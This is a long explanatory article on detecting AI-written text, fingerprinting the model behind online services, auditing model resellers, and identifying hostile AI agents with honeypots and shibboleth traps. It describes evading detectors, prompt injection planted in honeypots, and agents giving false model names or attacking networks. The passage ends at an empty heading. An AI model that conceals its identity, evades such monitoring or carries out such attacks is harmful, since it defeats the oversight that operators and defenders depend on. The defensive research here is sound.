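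The evader has to make those attempts, while the defender has to collect new examples, retrain the detector and put up with the text that gets through in the meantime. Training the researchers' small classifier took about 20 minutes on one graphics chip. Good commercial detection costs more. The Decoder reports that Pangram raised prices two- to tenfold with its latest version, to $0.05 per 100 words. A defender can also catch more AI text by accepting more false alarms, which harm innocent writers. Pangram says that several of its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but it won't accept their higher false positive rates.

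A detector can miss text from a new model even when no one is trying to evade it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram recognised AI involvement in only 34 percent of its abstracts. Detection improved greatly after an update in May. Pangram had reported a detection rate of 99.5 percent in its own test at the time, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

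A platform can scan old posts again after updating its detector, which gives defenders one advantage over evaders who have already posted. But the detector's training data must still include text from old models. Nakajima and Mizuno found that classifiers trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2 percent of GPT-4's rewrites.

Ren and colleagues propose adapting the detector to the texts it receives. Using known human writing and an unsorted batch of new texts, the detector is trained to accept all the known writing as human while accepting as little of the batch as possible. If many people have used the same model or humanizer, their texts share patterns that are noticeable across the batch but not in any single text.

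In the third round, this method caught 99 percent of the machine text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on machine and human text, was 94.4 percent, so it must have wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the human text. At that error rate, the method is better suited to estimating how much of a batch came from machines than to accusing a particular person of using AI. Most of these tests used single sentences, and longer texts might give better results.

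Human writing changes as well. Ren and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on later ones. It wrongly flagged 14 percent of human sentences from 2010 and 27 percent from 2020. Developers need recent human writing to keep detectors accurate, but any text written after 2022 might be machine-generated. Paying people to write under supervision is expensive, and what they produce may not resemble what people write elsewhere.

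### Whether detection must eventually fail

The game might have a final winner if machines learned to write exactly as people do. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out how good a detector could possibly be as the two kinds of writing grow closer:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, also called AUC, is here the chance that a machine text scores higher than a human one. TV is the total variation distance between machine and human writing. For any set of possible texts, the machine and a person each have some probability of writing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all such sets.

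The bound follows from this definition. The texts that a detector flags are one such collection, so the detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most TV, as in Garland's argument. AUROC is the area under a graph of TPR against FPR. The best possible graph starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area above it is a triangle in the upper left corner whose two shorter sides are both 1 − TV. The area under the graph is therefore 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula above.

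If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector would catch at most 21 percent of machine texts. An AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

Nobody can measure TV directly for all possible writing, but a working detector shows that it can't be small. Balanced accuracy is at most (1 + TV)/2, so Pangram's 98 percent on the plainly generated abstracts implies a TV of about 0.96 or more for that kind of text. A successful evasion doesn't prove that TV has become small. Ren and colleagues found that a classifier trained on similar examples could separate even disguised sentences from human ones almost perfectly. Detectors currently fail mainly because they lack such examples. The bound would matter more for models fine-tuned to write like particular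 people.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector may have more than one text to judge. As the number of texts from the same source grows, the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI sets approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided the distributions for single texts differ at all.

Suppose a certain phrase appears in 60 percent of a machine's posts and 40 percent of people's posts, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance for a single post is then 0.2. If a platform flags every account that uses the phrase in more than half of 100 posts, it will wrongly flag about 2 percent of human accounts and miss about 3 percent of machine ones. With 300 posts, the false positive rate falls to about 0.02 percent, low enough for suspensions in the earlier example. This calculation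 assumes the posts are independent, but *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that Chakraborty's result also has a version for samples that are not independent.

The single-text bound applies to a student's essay or one phishing email. Chakraborty's reply applies to an automated account that posts every day, as long as the investigator knows that the posts share a source. An account is harder to classify when a person writes half the posts. The reply also supports weighing all of an account's posts together instead of suspending it after any one flag, which would wrongly suspend most people who post often.

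More text doesn't protect a person whose own style resembles a machine's from being misidentified. If somebody naturally uses the telltale phrase in 60 percent of their posts, checking 300 posts will only increase the detector's confidence that a machine wrote them.

### Working out which model wrote a text

When one of these detectors correctly flags a text, investigators learn only that an AI wrote it. That AI may be an approved one, so they also want to identify the model.

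Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the source of each text without giving them a list of candidates. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35 percent of texts from the other eight companies. It rarely identified the exact model, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

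Some mistakes are systematic. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89 percent of texts from two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude. They attributed most texts from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI. The researchers think distillation is a likely reason, since a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its style. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling Claude, and the detectors detected the same dry wit in the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 texts as in Claude's.

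Suppose a platform receives 100 texts from Claude, which it has approved, and 100 from a private copy of GLM-5.3. Fable 5.2 would attribute nearly all of the first group and about 89 of the second to Claude, so only 53 percent of the texts it attributed to Claude would be Claude's. If the platform ignored every text attributed to an approved model, it would miss about nine-tenths of the GLM-5.3 texts.

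Identifying which model wrote a text is easier when there are few candidates. *MELD* reports 92 percent accuracy at choosing among seven families of models, where guessing would score 14 percent. But a classifier that must choose one of the seven will always be wrong when the text comes from a model outside them. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) also notes that attribution doesn't always carry over from one language to another.

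*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) finds that existing methods get much worse on unfamiliar kinds of writing and on later versions of a model. Its method, ATLAS, learns how each family of models generates text, calculates how probable a text is under each, and picks the family with the highest probability. ATLAS identified the known teacher of every distilled model in the study. This could help an investigator work out why GLM-5.3 reads like Claude, but not who is running it.

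Even perfect attribution, like a watermark, would not distinguish text from a bank's approved copy of an open-weight model from text produced by a fraudster's identical copy.

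## Finding out which model runs behind a service

An investigator can test the model behind a chatbot or other online service without seeing its weights. The investigator can choose questions, repeat them, and compare the answers with those of known models, rather than rely on text the model has already produced. A bank might do this to check that a supplier's assistant runs on the model the bank approved. A regulator might do it to find out whether a popular "uncensored" chatbot is an altered copy of a particular open-weight model.

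Asking a service which model it runs is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) asked a range of models to identify themselves. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered that it came from DeepMind. Models often learn such answers from training text that other models generated. An operator can also supply a false name in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each user's message.

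### From questions to a match

Most methods follow the same procedure:

1. Choose questions that different models answer differently but that any one model answers much the same way each time. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, give two examples of bad ones. A request for a romantic poem gets a different answer every time, even from the same model, while nearly every model gives the same answer about who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics.
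2. Collect several answers, by repeating questions or asking many different ones, because the software picks tokens partly at random.
3. Put the same questions to reference models whose identity is known, and find the one whose answers are most similar.
4. Decide whether that model is similar enough. If not, the answer is "none of these".

LLMmap is the usual starting point. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate prompts and used a simple search to choose eight that worked well together. The candidates included asking who created the model, asking for something harmful (models word their refusals differently), and mixing several languages in one greeting. A small neural network, with about 8 million parameters, takes the eight prompts and the service's responses as input and outputs the name of a model.

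The researchers trained it by running 42 model versions under many combinations of system prompt and other settings, then tested it on combinations it hadn't seen. It named the right version 95.3 percent of the time, and about 90 percent of the time after only three questions. Its worst result was on Llama-3-70B, which it sometimes confused with another company's fine-tuned version of the same model.

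A second version of LLMmap turns the answers into a signature of 384 numbers. An investigator can add a new model by storing its signature in a database, without retraining the network. This version identified models the network had never trained on with 81 percent accuracy. A separate check for whether a model was missing from the database was right about 82 percent of the time.

These results haven't held up well under more realistic conditions. Li and colleagues disguised 12 models with 18 system prompts, many of them long instructions like those real services use. LLMmap picked the right model from 27 candidates 36.6 percent of the time. Its fixed questions also stand out when sent to a service with a narrow purpose, and a filter for off-topic requests rejected 133 of 144.

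AdaptPrint has a language model write questions suited to the service, such as medical questions for a medical assistant. It then gives each candidate model the first part of the service's answer and checks which model's continuation most resembles the rest. It also compares answers to a follow-up question. This raised accuracy to 80.6 percent and cost about 4 cents per service on average.

### Comparing one-word answers

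When asked to choose at random, language models tend to favour particular answers, which differ from model to model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. The full test has ten tasks of this kind, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, each in four languages. Bruckner put all 40 questions to 165 models, usually 30 times each, through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. Collecting the 326,047 answers cost $34.44, or 21 cents per model.

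To compare two sets of answers, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p × log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q/m)

Here p and q are an answer's shares in the two sets, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all the answers. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no answer in common. Suppose an unknown service gives the answers in the second column below. The shares are invented, but those for the reference models follow the pattern Bruckner found.

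| Answer | Unknown service | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 57 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Distance from the service | | 0.01 | 0.31 | 1 |

For Qwen3-Max, the average shares of 42, 37 and 57 are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. The service's sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1), which is 0.208. Qwen3-Max's sum is log₂(1/0.75), which is 0.415. The average of the two sums is 0.31.

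One question is weak evidence of which model is answering, since many models often answer 42, so Bruckner averaged the distance over all 40 questions. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models' answers, though the two sets of distances overlap somewhat. At the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, the test rejected 7.3 percent of true matches and accepted the same share of false ones.

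The test is accurate enough for a customer who has reason to doubt one supplier, but not for a search across many services. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 services, of which 100 run a particular banned model. The test would correctly flag about 93 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 723 others, so only about one in nine flagged services would be running the banned model.

### Forty questions and a blind test

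Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, used everyday requests such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". The reference profiles record eight answers from each of 94 models to nearly all of 96 questions. Instead of measuring a distance, Parikh calculated how likely each model would have been to give the answers received:

score = Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

In this formula, n is the number of times the model gave that answer when Parikh built its profile, and N is the number of answers the profile holds for that question. V is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out.

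Suppose a service answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. One candidate gave that answer six times out of eight, another never did, and V is 20. The formula gives the answer a probability of 6.1/10, or 0.61, under the first candidate and 0.1/10, or 0.01, under the second, so it favours the first by 61 to 1. Adding logarithms across questions is equivalent to multiplying these ratios, so a few unusual answers can be enough to decide between the candidates.

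With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was 28 percent with five questions and 98 percent with all 96. On a similar test with 40 single answers, the Jensen–Shannon distance was right only 65 percent of the time, because one answer per question gives very little information about a distribution. The calculation is only counting, so an auditor can make each decision without an AI and read the answers behind it.

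Most of these test answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could make the method look more accurate than it is. Parikh therefore ran a blind test on ten models at another hosting company, DeepInfra, under random code names, and recorded the program's guesses before reading the key. The program identified all ten models when it had two answers to each question, and eight when it used only the best twenty questions. One of the two misses was nearly a tie. With only ten models, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69 percent. DeepInfra also supplies OpenRouter, so some of the reference answers may have come from the same machines.

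### When the model is not on the list

Parikh's program always picks one of its 94 models. It would match a private, altered model to the nearest relative, and Parikh hasn't tested any way for it to report that none of them match. This is a serious gap for policing, since an unsanctioned model is quite likely to be one that nobody has profiled.

AdaptPrint accepts its best candidate only if it beats the runner-up by a set margin. If the margin is 0.01 and the top two score 0.640 and 0.635, the answer is "none of these". A wider margin rejects more unknown models but also more correct identifications. The rule seems least suited to an unlisted copy of a listed model, because the copy might resemble its original so much more than any other candidate that the original easily clears the margin.

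In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) tested a harder version of the problem, identifying a model's exact configuration. They reason that regulators need to know whether a service still runs the configuration they audited, since a new system prompt or light editing of the weights can make a safe model unsafe. They built 237 configurations from 25 open-weight models by varying the system prompt, the quantization and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Five were abliterated. They asked each configuration for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and applied standard statistical tests of randomness to the results.

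FLIPS identified the right configuration 77 percent of the time. With a tenth of the configurations missing from the reference set, however, it identified only 41 percent of the missing ones as new, and when it labelled a configuration new, it was right only 23 percent of the time. In 91 percent of the tests on missing configurations, the closest match differed from the real configuration in a single setting.

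Whether a test should distinguish abliterated models from their originals depends on its purpose. LLMmap, which is designed to ignore such changes, generally identified the abliterated models as the originals. That helps a developer trace copies of its model, but it would lead a regulator to approve a model that no longer refuses anything. FLIPS correctly identified the abliterated versions about 75 percent of the time, but only because it already had those versions on file.

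| Method | Reference set | Queries per service | Result | Models not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 42 versions | 8 | 95.3% correct | 82% accuracy in a separate check |
| AdaptPrint | 27 models | 6 | 80.6% correct | Depends on the margin |
| Bruckner | 165 models | About 600 | 7.3% of true matches rejected, 7.3% of false ones accepted | Can reject a claimed identity |
| | | About 120 | 10.6% for both errors | |
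| Parikh | 94 models | 40 | 92.5% correct | Untested |
| FLIPS | 237 configurations | 32 | 77% correct | Recognises 41% |

The accuracy figures in the table come from different models and conditions. Only AdaptPrint's score comes mainly from tests with long, service-style system prompts.

### Auditing commercial services

Early audits checked only whether a company selling access to an open-weight model really served the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected continuations of the same short passages from the company and from the official model, then compared them position by position. If two continuations from different sources agree less often than two from the same source, by more than chance would explain, the sources differ. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models failed this test, which cost less than a dollar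 per audit.

When a service fails the test, the result doesn't show why. The service might be using a cheaper model, a quantized one, or just different software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test seldom detected quantization in the smaller models it examined. It also found large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable host, and attributed them to the software that ran them.

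Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. With identical weights, the probability of "Yes" was 38 percent on one combination of software and graphics chip and 56 percent on another. The difference comes from rounding, which makes totals vary slightly when computers add the same numbers in a different order.

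Audits that look for the nearest known model are more informative. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 services on OpenRouter that claimed to run one of 13 open models. The audit cost $7.20. Ninety-two services matched their claims, and the four that didn't were quite different from one another.

One service advertised Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers resembled those of Google's Gemma 4. When it was asked its name three times, two of its replies named Gemma 4. The billing records were better evidence, because customers pay by the token and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For three test messages, the service charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Those counts exactly match Gemma 4's elsewhere, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release and didn't address the token counts. The service disappeared from OpenRouter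 within a week of Parikh reporting it.

Another service advertised Kimi K2.5 but looked like an older version of it. Other hosts' copies gave the same result once Parikh turned off their step-by-step reasoning, so the mismatch probably comes from that setting. The remaining two cases are unresolved, and one involves the developer Mistral's own service. An auditor who treated all four mismatches as fraud would probably have accused someone falsely.

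Unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, called "shadow APIs", look much worse. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites an audit in which about 46 percent of these services failed a fingerprint check. One that claimed to offer GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

A reseller can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. IRIS, a method from Zhang and colleagues, estimates the share of diverted requests by counting answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. Suppose 2 percent of the real model's answers are unusual, and 50 percent of the substitute's. If the reseller diverts 30 percent of requests, the expected share of unusual answers is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50, or 16.4 percent. An auditor who observes 16.4 percent can calculate the diverted share as (16.4 − 2) / (50 − 2) = 0.30. On pairs of models that were different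 enough for the test, IRIS detected a 30 percent diversion 85 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 1.7 percent.

### What a match proves

The American company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model. In July 2026, Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between its one-word answers and those of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. That is almost exactly the typical distance between two halves of a single model's answers. Parikh later used different questions and found that the two models were each other's closest match among the 94 models.

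Two independent tests make coincidence unlikely. The simplest explanation is that Writer built Palmyra X5 on Qwen, but as Parikh notes, the match shows only that the two models answer alike. Distillation can also produce a resemblance, as it probably did with GLM-5.3 and Claude. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, although it named GLM-5.2 as the base for the successor. Building on Qwen would not in itself show that Writer had done anything wrong, since companies can legitimately build products on open-weight models.

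A fingerprint match can't show that a service behaves like the model it matches, because a different system prompt can change the same weights' output. Operators can also imitate another model's fingerprint, so a match is weaker evidence when the operator has a reason to deceive.

A model can be built on another and still not match it. Nvidia documented that it built one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's test that model was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Presumably, Nvidia's further training had replaced most of Llama's typical behavior.

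### How alterations affect identification

System prompts make identification harder but rarely impossible. In Parikh's tests, "You are a helpful assistant" reduced accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona named Ava by 9 to 16. Asking more questions recovered most of the loss. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was back above 90 percent.

Quantization usually leaves a model recognisable, but the quantized version is difficult to tell from the original, especially if the quantization is mild. Without a system prompt and at the highest temperature tested, FLIPS correctly identified 87 percent of four-bit versions but only 61 percent of eight-bit ones, which stay closer to the full-precision model.

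Even a little fine-tuning can be detected. Gao and colleagues could usually tell a fine-tuned Llama model from the original after 42 training steps, including when they trained it on computer code and tested it on encyclopedia text. Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its parent is a separate problem. AdaptPrint identified the right parent in 8 of 12 tests, but these covered only two fine-tuned models, each at six randomness settings. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 11. Merging complicates tracing because a blend of two models has two parents.

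*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen et al., 2026) tested more broadly whether one model's descent from another can be detected. Its 149 models included fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions of seven originals, as well as copies with new system prompts. The paper's own method, ZeroPrint, replaces a few words in a request with similar ones and measures how much the answer changes, on the theory that this sensitivity reveals more about the weights than the answer does. With up to 200 queries per model, five methods that relied on questions had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. ZeroPrint was the best of the five, and it identified 37 percent of true descendants at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

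### Testing descent with the weights

Investigators who have the weights can do considerably better. Shao and colleagues also tested REEF, which compares the numbers two models compute internally while processing the same text. It had an AUC of 0.90 and caught 63 percent of descendants at the same false positive rate.

A more direct approach is to compare the models' weights. Suppose three weights in the original model are 0.7312, −0.2105 and 0.0941. After light fine-tuning, they might be 0.7309, −0.2101 and 0.0944. An independently trained model would have unrelated numbers in those positions, and with billions of weights to compare, a close match throughout can't be an accident. Shao and colleagues cite a study in which methods of this kind were nearly perfect. A direct comparison would probably not detect distillation, because the student model has its own weights.

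Anyone can run these tests on a model from a public library, and police could run them on a computer they have seized. For a commercial service, a regulator would need legal powers or the company's cooperation. Richardeau and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, regulators can request full access to a model but must show that it is necessary and proportionate. Proving that a model descends from an approved one doesn't show that it is safe, because an abliterated model can have nearly the same weights as the approved original.

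### Systems that answer no questions

All the tests that rely on questions work only if the service answers them. Some of the exposed Ollama machines that SentinelLABS and Censys found would presumably respond to an investigator's questions, but an investigator doesn't have permission to question a machine just because it is reachable. Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap only on applications they controlled and say that others should use it only with the owner's explicit consent.

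The main limit on using fingerprinting to police unsanctioned AI is that investigators must be able to send the model questions. They can't do this if someone runs it on a private computer with Ollama's default setting, which accepts connections only from that computer, or if a criminal group or company keeps it for internal use. Better questions don't solve this problem. Investigators can then study only what leaves the machine, such as text the owner publishes or, if the model works as an agent, its activity on other people's networks.

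## Spotting unsanctioned AI agents on a network

When an agent attacks a system, the defender sees its requests, when they arrive and, if the agent logs in, the commands it runs. The model, its instructions and its harness (the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions) stay on the attacker's side. In July 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model and harness behind one campaign as DeepSeek and Hermes Agent, but it learned this from logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues explain in *Say Shibboleth* (2026).

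A website can record somewhat more. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had several web agents carry out the same tasks on a test site and logged how each agent set up its encrypted connection, what its web requests contained and what it did on the page. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to tell 14 models apart using only actions and timings. Their method assumes that the site has already recognised the visitor as an agent. Much of the evidence on recognising agents comes from decoys.

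### Palisade's honeypot

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service that attracts intruders and records what they do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes one that Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI hacking, ran on the public internet for about three months. The honeypot imitated a poorly secured server that accepts remote logins. It had ten internet addresses in various countries, and some of its domain names suggested a government defence department.

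One of its two tests uses prompt injection, which means planting an instruction where a language model will read it. For example, the server's reply to an ordinary command might mention a secret command whose key is the name of the first US president. A conventional attack script does not respond to such a note, but a language model may work out the answer and type it. A person could do the same, so the other test measures speed. Palisade's own trial agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, which is faster than people can read and type. Speed alone would not be enough to identify an agent, because most scripts are just as fast.

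By January 2025 the honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents, meaning visitors that passed the injection test. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post by Palisade with a slightly earlier count, reports that only one of the eight had also passed the speed test. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person. By early 2026 the honeypot had recorded over 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed by both tests, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard already showed the same 14 and three in December 2025. Ten of the 14 detections came from three addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

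With about 8.1 million attempts, a false positive rate of one in a million would produce about eight false alarms, as many as the honeypot's total detections. The real rate may be much lower, since a script has almost no chance of naming a president by accident. But to show that it is below one in a million, Palisade would need about 3 million attempts known not to come from AI agents, with no false alarms. The three detections that passed both tests are stronger evidence.

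The count also leaves out any agents that ignored the planted instructions, and nobody knows what share did. If the tests caught one agent in 100, the three confirmed cases would imply about 300 agents. Reworr and Volkov add that their decoy attracted general internet scanning and would not reveal attackers who choose valuable targets, or people who use AI for only part of the work. The figures also predate most of 2026, including the reports of the hacker whose agents broke into more than 100 companies' websites.

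### Making an agent write something

LLMmap identifies a model by asking it questions, which the target of an attack cannot normally do. Pasquini and colleagues therefore build decoys that require an intruder to supply revealing information. They call them shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced one word.

Their main example is a server that appears to hold access keys for electricity substations. It uses MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, and works as follows:

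1. The agent asks to open a session. The server refuses until the agent names the model it runs on, in the format that hosting companies use. It also rejects placeholders such as "test-model" and the names of retired models.
2. The agent asks for a site's keys. The server asks it to write several short documents, including a log entry, a risk assessment and a plan for undoing the change.
3. The agent writes the documents. The server rejects any that are under 80 characters or that repeat an earlier one.
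4. The server releases fake keys, and the defender keeps the model names and the documents.

Companies often require similar paperwork before changing an important system, so the requests look ordinary.

How much a request reveals depends on how differently agents respond to it. Pasquini and colleagues call each such point of contact a gate and define its power to separate agents as:

δ = average of TV(A, B) over all pairs of configurations A and B

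A configuration is a model together with its harness. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the probabilities of A's and B's inputs differ. Suppose a gate asks for a username. Agent A enters "admin" 80 percent of the time and agent B 70 percent, and both otherwise enter "root". TV is only 0.1, so the username is weak evidence of which agent entered it. If another gate asks for a log entry, and A begins 90 percent of its entries with "Planned change" but B only 5 percent, TV is at least 0.85. When δ is 1, a single input is enough to tell any two configurations apart.

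Nobody can list the probability of every possible log entry, so the researchers estimated how well each trap worked. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 5 built a trap, and five models attacked it repeatedly. Another agent then tried to sort the recorded attacks by attacker without seeing the labels. The results guided the next version of the trap.

### Reading the names and the writing

Agents often give several names. They gave at least one false name in 32 percent of runs, and 13 of the 15 models in the study claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a retired model. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models before its own. The program therefore takes the first name that has the right format, refers to a real model and isn't on a list of common false answers. This rule picked the right model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent for accepting the first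 name.

If no name qualifies, the program compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It counts sequences of two to five characters, gives extra weight to those that are rare in other texts, and averages the results into a long list of numbers, f. Each known model has a similar list, T, and μ is the average across the known samples. The program picks the model with the highest value of:

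similarity = cos(f − μ, T − μ)

The cosine is 1 when f and T differ from the average in the same direction and −1 when they differ in opposite directions. Suppose only two character sequences mattered, each with an average score of 0.5. An agent that scores 0.8 and 0.4 differs from the average by +0.3 and −0.1. A known model that scores 0.7 and 0.4 has a cosine of 0.99 with the agent, while one that scores 0.4 and 0.7 has a cosine of −0.71. This comparison doesn't require AI, although designing the trap did.

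The researchers tested the method on seven kinds of attack, such as collecting passwords or leaving a hidden way back in. The ranges in the table cover tests under familiar conditions, tests with an unfamiliar kind of attack, and tests with an unfamiliar harness.

| Trap | Names only | Writing only | Names, then writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server with substation keys | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
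| Desk for approving system changes | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| Remote-login server | 84% | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of the method's accuracy comes from agents giving their real names, and their writing adds only two or three percentage points. The program recognised GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Barry found to be the best at hacking, from writing alone only 21 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for random guessing among 15 models.

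Asking for the model's name as part of an ordinary procedure worked much better than prompt injection. In a separate test with five models, the MCP trap obtained the agent's true model name in 14 of 15 runs, while injected instructions obtained it in none of 30. Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results measure how well the traps identify a model once an agent has engaged with them, but provide no false positive rate for people or scripts.

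### When agents conceal their names

An attacker can tell an agent to give a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues tested this with six models on the change-approval trap, the agents gave the false name in 92 percent of runs. The program accepts any plausible name, so its accuracy fell to 8 percent, the share of runs in which the agents gave their own names.

The program still identified the right model from its writing alone in 77 percent of runs where models were told to lie, compared with 81 percent when the same models had no such instruction. Both figures are well above the 51 to 54 percent in the main experiment, probably because this test was easier. It used six models and one kind of attack, and the program already had writing samples from every model, harness and task.

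The researchers then changed the program to accept a name only if it had writing samples for that model, and otherwise to identify the model from its writing. Accuracy under concealment rose to 79 percent. But the false names in the test all belonged to models for which the program had no samples. If an attacker used the name of a model with samples, the program would accept it. A more cautious defender could reject any name that doesn't match the writing, but identification from writing is often wrong, so this would also reject many true names. The experiment didn't include agents that try to disguise how they write.

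### Recognising the harness

Writing style reveals little about the harness, so the researchers built another trap around how harnesses carry out a model's actions. It is a decoy control system whose log appears to leak three credentials. Some harnesses automatically shorten anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it, and each has its own rules:

| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
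|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Shortened | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part access key | Shortened | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part access key | Shortened | Shortened | Whole | Whole |

If an agent tries to log in with a shortened two-part key, it is probably running in Hermes Agent. If it uses the whole three-part key, the only remaining candidates are OpenCode and Claude Code. To tell them apart, the decoy waits 150 seconds before answering a request and records whether and when the harness times out. It also checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another.

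These rules identified the right harness in 92 percent of runs. The researchers wrote them from the harnesses' default settings before the test, so they could not have tailored them to it. The evidence was conclusive in 44 percent of runs. Most of the others depended on weaker signs that the model could have produced itself, for instance by setting its own time limit. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result may partly reflect the model. Editing an open-source harness's code could also change the behaviour these rules depend on.

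### Why a short list of suspects flatters a test

Trace, a method that Ediga and Chattopadhyay published in 2026, scores higher than Shibboleth. It uses only the commands that an agent types on a honeypot, and Pasquini and colleagues report that it identifies the right model family in 98 percent of sessions. The test included seven models, each from a different family, and all of them attacked in the same practice exercise.

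That test is much easier, partly because a random guess among seven models is right 14 percent of the time, about twice as often as a guess among 15. With one model per family, Trace didn't have to distinguish close relatives such as GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. It could also rely on behavior that appears only in that exercise. When Pasquini and colleagues tested their MCP trap on an unfamiliar kind of attack, its accuracy using writing alone fell from 45 to 36 percent.

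A bigger problem is that the test included no unlisted models. Parikh's classifier always picks a model from its list, so it will get any unlisted model wrong. Suppose 100 agents attack a company, and 30 of them run models the classifier has never seen. Even if it is right about 98 percent of the other 70, it will correctly name only about 69 of the 100. Lugoloobi and colleagues test for this by leaving one agent at a time out of the training data and checking whether the classifier labels it "unknown".

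Shibboleth has the same weakness when it relies on writing, but adding a new model to its list takes only a few samples. Names can also reveal a new model. In a small public trial, a trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, though the experiments had included neither the model nor the harness. The 15 models in the study were ordinary releases, so it isn't known how well the traps identify abliterated or fine-tuned copies.

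### A plan that combines several detectors

Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that no single method will catch every hostile agent. Their May 2026 plan, "detection-in-depth", combines agent identifiers, honeypots, shared reporting and AI that sorts security alerts.

An intruder has to get past several defences and may need many attempts. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of detection, an intruder who needs 20 attempts has a 12 percent chance of going undetected. Raising the chance of detection to 20 percent per attempt cuts that to about 1 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic if they all face the same kind of detector.

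### Agent identifiers

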